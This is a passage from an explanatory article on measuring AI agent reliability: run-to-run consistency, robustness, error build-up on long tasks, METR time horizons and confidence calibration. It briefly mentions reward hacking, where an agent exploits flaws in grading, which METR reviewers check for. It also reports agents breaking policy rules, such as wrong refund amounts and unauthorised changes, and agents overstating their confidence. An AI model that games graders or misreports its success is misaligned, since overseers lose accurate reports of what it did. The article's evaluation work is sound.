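An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently across runs. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard solved 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 was the fifth highest. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, whereas pass^k combines the two in one figure.

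The first version of the paper miscalculated this score. The researchers divided the sample variance of each task's results by p(1 − p) and subtracted the ratio from 1. When K pass/fail runs disagree, that ratio is always K/(K − 1), or 1.25 for five runs, so the score was negative and the software replaced it with 0. A task with four successes in five therefore scored 0, the same as a task with three. The corrected formula divides the observed variance, p(1 − p), by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtracts the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, a web page that documents the measures, still shows the faulty formula, and anyone who uses that formula will get scores that are too low.

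The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with ten, because the runs often split unevenly by luck. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

Two scores compare the steps an agent took in two runs, and both equal 1 when the runs match. The first uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, in this case how often each type of action occurred in each run. The second uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the refund assistant looks up the order, reads the policy, issues a refund and writes to the customer, but on the next run reads the policy before looking up the order. The mix of actions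 is the same, so the first score is 1. Swapping two steps takes two edits in a sequence of four, so the second score is 0.5.

All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and consider it a sign of unstable planning. In the refund example, the change of order is harmless, but it would matter if the assistant issued the refund before reading the policy. Changes of order also make records harder to audit.

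The cost of a task also varied between runs. If cost varies by 20% of its mean and time by 30%, the average variation is 0.25 and the resource score is exp(−0.25), or 0.78. Scores were lower on GAIA, where agents search the open web and can reach the same answer by a short or a long route.

### Results under changed conditions

Most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Many lost more accuracy when requests were reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive because a reworded request contains the same information, unlike a failed tool call.

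The design of the fault test explains part of the contrast. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software that injected a fault then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that returned an error to the agent was only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

In a task with ten tool calls, an agent had about a 19% chance of encountering at least one error, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents handle broken tools well.

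Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking change. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent to different websites, and every later step builds on what it finds there. The refund assistant is more like the airline agent, but its customers' messages are messier than test instructions.

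The robustness scores also miss some changes because they compare averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its score is still 1.00. To find out whether individual customers would get different results, a tester has to compare the agent's results on the original and reworded versions of each task.

### Broken rules and wrong amounts

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the record of each airline conversation for broken rules. The rules required agents to check customers' identity, charge and refund correct amounts, make only authorised changes, and refuse exceptions the policy did not allow. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity.

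Each agent's safety score is one minus the risk measure described earlier, which is the violation rate times the average severity. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. The agent that ranked second for overall reliability broke a rule on 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, so it scored 1 − 0.06 × 0.53 = 0.97. A refund assistant with the same score could break rules on 600 requests a day.

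### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do, and that they tried only one scaffold on each. A scaffold that retries failed steps or checks its work might produce a different profile. They used a model to judge violations, and it could have made mistakes. Which scores to use, and whether to weight them equally when combining them, is partly a matter of opinion.

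The researchers also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. They could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they ran those models at their default settings. Some of the variation in those models' outputs may therefore come from deliberate sampling, which makes them harder to compare with the other models.

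The airline results come from only 26 tasks. If an agent solves 80% of them and mostly gives the same result each time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between agents on this test could easily be due to chance. The overall finding, that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, comes from many agents and both benchmarks.

Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks twice for party ideas wants different suggestions the second time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out any score that conflicts with their purpose. The retailer needs consistent refund decisions, but the wording of its messages can vary.

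### Later evidence

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% of them for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. Each model's average score across all the repeated tasks barely changed, because better results on some tasks offset worse results on others, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the variation.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an outcome consistency of 0.86 over four tasks, and 0.73 on one of them, estimating redshifts in astronomy. In 42% of the combinations of task and agent setup, the agent finished the task on some runs but not on others. A test that scores only finished runs would leave out these failures.

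*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests in which models diagnosed the root causes of faults, with three attempts per case. Agents using a model called Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases on some attempts but not all. With the stronger Sol, that share fell to 7% or 8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Sol's main advantage was therefore consistency. This conflicts with the slow progress in the Princeton study, but two models on one kind of task are too little evidence to resolve the disagreement.

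Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, disputes the pattern of agents taking similar actions in varying order. Six models ran 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The order of their tool calls scored 0.87 for consistency, measured by edit distance, which was higher than every agent in the Princeton study. The details they entered into those calls, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1, which should have increased variation, so the order was most likely consistent because the tasks were short. Even the hard ones took about three tool calls, which allows few different orders. The tools were also simulated and always gave the same response to the same input.

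In Yagubyan's test, agents were correct on 90% of runs where the sequence of tools was most stable and 61% where it was least stable. Variation in the details of the tool calls made no significant difference to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That conclusion does not apply to refunds, where one of the details is the amount of money. Yao and colleagues attributed 55% of 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o to wrong details in tool calls or wrong information given to the customer. Wrong amounts were the main violation in the Princeton study.

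Stable behaviour is a less dependable sign of success on difficult tasks, where an agent that takes the same steps every time may be repeating the same mistake. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that four models were more often correct on tasks where their actions varied little, but on the hardest tasks the relationship reversed for three of them.

### A repeat test for the refund assistant

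The retailer can find out which kind of assistant it has by running 200 requests five times each. At $0.05 a run, this costs $50. Having an employee work out the correct decision for each request costs another $600, but this is needed only once per request because a program can compare all five runs with that decision.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Applied to the two versions of the assistant that are each right 95% of the time, this gives very different expected results:

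| | Right on all five runs | Mixed | Wrong on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on gift-card orders | 190 requests | 0 | 10 |
| Fails at random | 155 requests | 45 | 0 |

The retailer can then reuse the same 200 requests to test how the assistant handles rewording, preferably with real customers' phrasing, and how it handles tool faults, with every injected error reaching the assistant. To compare two versions of the assistant, the retailer can count each version's successes on each request and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard method for paired results. This test can detect improvement from two successes in five runs to four, which pass^5 would miss because it counts both as failures.

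## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. Then:

chance of success = pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The calculation is the same as for pass^k when every task is equally hard, with steps in place of runs.

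The refund assistant takes four steps on each request. If the steps are equally risky, its 95% accuracy means that each succeeds 98.7% of the time. If the retailer then gave it disputes with wholesale customers, which take 40 such steps, the assistant would settle only 60% of them correctly. To get back to 95%, it would have to cut its mistakes from one in 78 steps to one in 780.

### Repaired mistakes and related errors

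Real agents often do better than this, partly because they notice mistakes and fix them. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Voting at each step can also remove errors before they spread. But agents can't always undo a mistake once they have acted on it. The refund assistant can reread the policy, but it cannot easily recover money it has already sent.

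Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an agent misreads a file format used in one task out of ten, so it errs on 10% of steps in those tasks and never errs in the others. It still averages one error per 100 steps, but it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly across tasks. For a given average error rate, variation between tasks always raises the share of long tasks completed. Step accuracy averaged over many different tasks is therefore a poor predictor of success on long ones.

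### How METR measures a time horizon

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures length by how long the task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

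METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. It then launches six independent runs of the model on each task, though eight were typical in some of its published data. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

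Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The formula that METR gives in an analysis of its method is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, and h and β are fitted to the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is far below the 50% horizon when β is small.

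A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. By the same rule, the retailer's 10,000 daily refund requests are 10,000 short tasks.

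### Recent estimates

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the model's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine learning tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

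METR published newer results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

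Most human completion times in the new suite are estimates. In the older suite, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. If the new ones are equally rough, a task listed at 40 hours could take 10 hours or 160.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

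### A constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. This is the step model with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves with every additional h of task length, as a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

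The horizon for any success rate s is therefore h × ln(1/s) / ln 2, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of h, or about one-seventieth.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The table compares both models with the constant-rate prediction. Its last two columns are extrapolations, since METR does not report 99% horizons.

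| | GPT-5, first estimate | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2 h 17 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 95% interval | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Measured 80% horizon | 25 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 44 min | 3 h 51 min |
| Measured 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 99% horizon at a constant failure rate | 2 min | 10 min |
| 99% horizon on a logistic curve | about 30 s | about 20 s |

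Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the logistic curve METR uses. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. Agents do sometimes fail such tasks, so the fitted curve is shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to a little under a quarter. A separate mistake in METR's fitting, corrected in March 2026, had also made the curves too shallow, so GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is probably too low.

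Rough estimates of how long tasks take humans also lower the ratio. When METR adjusted for them using four different curves, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was between 0.17 and 0.20, closer to Ord's 0.32 but still well below it. One of the curves, the Weibull, allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its adjusted horizons imply that the failure rate per minute after eight hours is about half the rate after one hour.

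Differences between tasks can produce this pattern even if the failure rate on each task stays constant over time. The agent soon fails the tasks that are hard for it, so those it is still working on after several hours are mostly easy for it. METR's results for GPT-5 show large differences among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

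The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. By contrast, an agent with a constant failure rate and a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 99% of 2-minute tasks but only 84% of 30-minute ones. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this flat range, so a small change in its success rate changes the horizon a lot.

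Ord's model is therefore useful for rough calculations, but it does not fit METR's data closely. At a 99% success rate, its extrapolation for Opus 4.6 differs from the logistic curve's by a factor of about 30. The logistic curve also gives Opus 4.6 a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5, even though Opus 4.6 is the stronger model.

### Which success rate to report

METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success, and gives practical reasons for not going higher. An accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about three of 300 sound tasks of one length. If 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible because of faults, even a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon. METR's analysis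 also mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If so, the 99% horizon will eventually reach the current 50% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, this would take about 22 months if the 99% horizon is now one-seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, and about 40 months if the gap is as large as the logistic curve gives for Opus 4.6.

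Critics object that users can learn little from a 50% horizon about which work they can depend on an agent to do. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs to know how long a task can be before the agent fails too often, and that limit could be minutes even when the 50% horizon is hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts with companies' own records of how their staff use agents. By his estimates, which Faisal also reports, the 80% horizon in real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. These extrapolations were based on a general index of AI capability and are not METR measurements of these models. The estimates and the extrapolations both use an 80% success rate, so the gap between them is evidence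 about the messiness of real work and errors in the forecasts more than about the choice of threshold.

METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Length alone is also a weak guide to success in OpenAI's data, published in *Research acceleration* (2026) and described by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

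GPT-5's overall success rate doesn't show how much retrying would help a user. In METR's tests, the model failed a third of tasks on every attempt and had mixed results on another third. Retrying would have helped only with the mixed third, so it would have produced a correct result on about two-thirds of tasks at most. If the model instead had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every two-hour task, a user who could recognise a correct result would get one within six attempts 98% of the time.

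The third of tasks on which the agent always succeeded is more encouraging, since those tasks were several times longer than the model's 80% horizon. An agent can be dependable on some long tasks even if its average success rate at that length is poor. But six successes are weak evidence of dependability, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six 53% of the time. Before leaving wholesale disputes to the assistant, the retailer would need to test it on many disputes of each kind to find which kinds it settles correctly almost every time.

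## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

The retailer could test less if the refund assistant's confidence showed which decisions were likely to be wrong. An employee would then check only the low-confidence ones. This works only if the assistant is less confident in its wrong decisions than in its right ones, and the retailer knows what error rate to expect at each level of confidence.

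### Calibration and discrimination

With perfect calibration, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

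Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Testers measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

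Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Suppose three versions of the refund assistant each make ten decisions and get eight right. The first always reports 80% confidence. The other two report higher confidence on six decisions, all of them right, and lower confidence on four, two of which are wrong.

| | Always 80% | 95% on six, 60% on four | 99% on six, 90% on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
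| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.106 | 0.164 |

The version that assigns 80% confidence to every decision is perfectly calibrated, but an employee has to check all ten decisions to be sure of finding the two wrong ones. With either of the other versions, the employee only has to check the four decisions with lower confidence. The version that assigns 99% and 90% ranks its decisions as well as the one that assigns 95% and 60%, but a retailer that took the 90% literally would expect one error in ten among decisions that are wrong half the time.

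ECE also depends on how the tester groups decisions into bins. If all ten decisions of the middle version went in one bin, average confidence would be 81%, accuracy would be 80%, and the ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.01.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

| Method | Access needed | Extra runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token | None | Reflect the wording as well as the answer |
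| Stated confidence | Text output | None, or one short question | Usually too high |
| Agreement among samples | Text output | About ten | Misses errors that repeat |
| Probes | Internal activations and a set of marked answers | None | Often fail on new subjects |

**Token probabilities.** The simplest confidence score of this kind multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. An answer of ten tokens at 95% each scores only 60%, even if every alternative wording would have meant the same thing. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that such scores measure the likelihood of the text rather than the probability that it is correct. For models that reason before answering, the score can instead be too high. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, which raises the probability of the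 final tokens. Most closed models, including GPT-5, do not provide token probabilities, according to *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025).

**Stated confidence.** When asked how sure they are, models tend to give figures that are too high, especially when they are working as agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made after it, though the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this is because agents assessing an action they have already committed to tend to justify it rather than criticise it. Kaddour and colleagues got the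 best calibration by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work.

Stated confidence also clusters on a few values, so it cannot rank answers finely. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) spreads the values out by using the probabilities of the other digits the model could have written, such as alternatives to the 9 and the 5 in "95". With the open model Qwen3-32B, this raised AUROC by 0.9 points over the stated number alone and by 4.7 points over token probabilities. The method again requires access to token probabilities.

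**Agreement among samples.** A tester can run the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. For free text, the difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers that imply each other and then measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version,

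semantic entropy = −Σ p_m ln p_m

where p_m is the share of samples with meaning m. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed on the exact wording scored 0.69, and so did a probe. The models were small or old by current standards, the largest being LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters.

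The method can group answers incorrectly. When some samples gave the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, it counted them as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. More seriously, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, sampling does not help with errors a model makes consistently. The version of the refund assistant that always fails on gift-card orders would give the same wrong answer every time. Ten extra runs would cost the retailer $0.50 per request, which is ten times the cost of the decision itself but a sixth of the cost of a human check.

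**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and predicts whether the answer will be right. It is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on every layer of a forecasting model. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had begun to reason. Their calibration depended on how they combined the activations. Two designs were similarly good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was much better calibrated.

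Researchers disagree about how much probes add. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a task where a probe could detect that a model was calculating from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence only separated results that looked plausible from those that didn't. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the advantage of probes to a misplaced threshold in the model's own output. The output already separated right answers from wrong ones, and a tester could correct the threshold from outside the model. The remaining advantage was between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC.

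### Correcting confidence after training

If confidence ranks answers well but is too high, the retailer can keep the ranking and change the numbers. Guo and colleagues popularised the standard method, temperature scaling, in 2017, after finding that the neural networks of the time were more overconfident than older, smaller ones. They divided a network's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities, and chose the T that best fitted a set of marked examples. For a single confidence figure c, the equivalent is:

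corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^(1/T))

Temperature scaling with T = 2.1 lowers a confidence of 99% to 90% and one of 95% to 80%. The answers and their ranking by confidence do not change, so AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore cannot help an assistant that always says 80% to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How training changes confidence

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stating a doubtful answer with certainty does not lower the reward.

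Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B in this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence, taken from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but its accuracy over five mathematics tests also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4%, so the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. When the researchers asked the model for its confidence, discrimination dropped almost to chance, from an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.53. They conclude that overconfidence grew, using a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By definition, this measure cannot exceed the full ECE, but several of their values do, so the rise in confidence and the loss of discrimination are better evidence for their conclusion.

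A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score has this property, and Damani and colleagues added it to the reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Their reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting p, which gives p − p(1 − p), or p². That rises with p, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, this reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised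 AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%.

The balance between the two parts of the reward affects accuracy. With the Brier score alone, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a model can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers at 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B this way, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. They also doubled the Brier term, which makes the expected reward p(2p − 1). This is negative when the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly, so giving up has a higher expected reward than trying. On a version of HotpotQA with some sources removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from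 21% to 10% on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Ma and colleagues find that even the balanced reward lowers accuracy, because the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict while the model is overconfident. On their mathematics tests, the balanced reward gave 56.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.139. Rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration gave 60.8% and 0.128. On one of the tests, the 2024 AIME competition, the balanced reward appeared to lower accuracy by seven points, but some of that drop could be chance because the competition has only 30 problems.

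*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another limit, which is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces during training. If a model nearly always outputs a confidence of 90% or 95%, training will rarely have a 40% to reinforce.

### Confidence in recent models

In the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, with Claude models among the strongest on both benchmarks, τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA's general-assistant tasks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration and discrimination were both slightly worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

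On the leaderboard of Princeton University's tracker, ECE ranges from 0.07 to 0.64 across the 15 agents, and AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80%, has the lowest AUROC, so its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones little better than chance. Its Brier score is 0.19, but it would have scored a better 0.16 by always reporting 80% confidence. By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents did better than they would have by always reporting their own average accuracy.

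Part of the improvement in calibration may come from accuracy alone, because a model that always reports 95% confidence becomes better calibrated as it gets more answers right. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, models at first had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. The current leader has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39 points, the same error a model would get by claiming about 94% confidence on every question. The runner-up, with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 points, must have reported much lower confidence.

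ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of one human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and reporting 25% each time. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

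More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that reasoning had almost no effect on how far agents overestimated their results. These findings are compatible because a Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right.

Models that report the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short quiz on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but reported an average confidence of only 89%. A retailer that switched models but kept its old confidence cut-off could let through far more errors,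 or send far more requests to employees, than it had planned.

A model's confidence can be very poorly calibrated and still help rank which problems it will solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. For the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its ratings implied about 54 successes, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. But it settled 24% of the conjectures it had rated at 75% or more and 7% of the others, and its AUROC was 0.71. With only nine successes, the standard error of that AUROC is roughly 0.1, so the ranking could be much weaker or stronger than the measured value suggests.

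The gap is probably inflated because the model chose the conjectures with its highest estimates, which also tend to be the ones it overrates most. Temperature scaling could not correct the estimates, because it can lower a stated 62% towards 50% but never below it. A correction would need a second parameter that lowers every estimate.

### Errors made with high confidence

An operator that checks only low-confidence answers will miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked gpt-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no questions of fact and required an answer to each. The model was wrong on 36% of the questions, and on 21% of all questions it was wrong while reporting at least 80% confidence. An employee who checked only answers below 80% confidence would have missed more than half of the errors.

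Confident errors may be no more fragile than confident correct answers, although some researchers expect a slight disturbance to expose them. Okutomi added small random changes to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. The states moved about as much on questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong as on those it had confidently got right. This evidence is indirect, because the three open models might have answered the questions differently. If the finding holds, repeating a question with small variations will leave many confident errors undetected.

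### Calibration on new subjects

Calibration learned on one subject often fails on another. After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues tested their models on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics:

| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
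| Stated, after correctness-only reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Separate model trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after reward with Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the Brier score in its reward did best on new subjects, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, hardly changed. This suggests that a new subject may require only recalibrating the confidence scores, not a new method.

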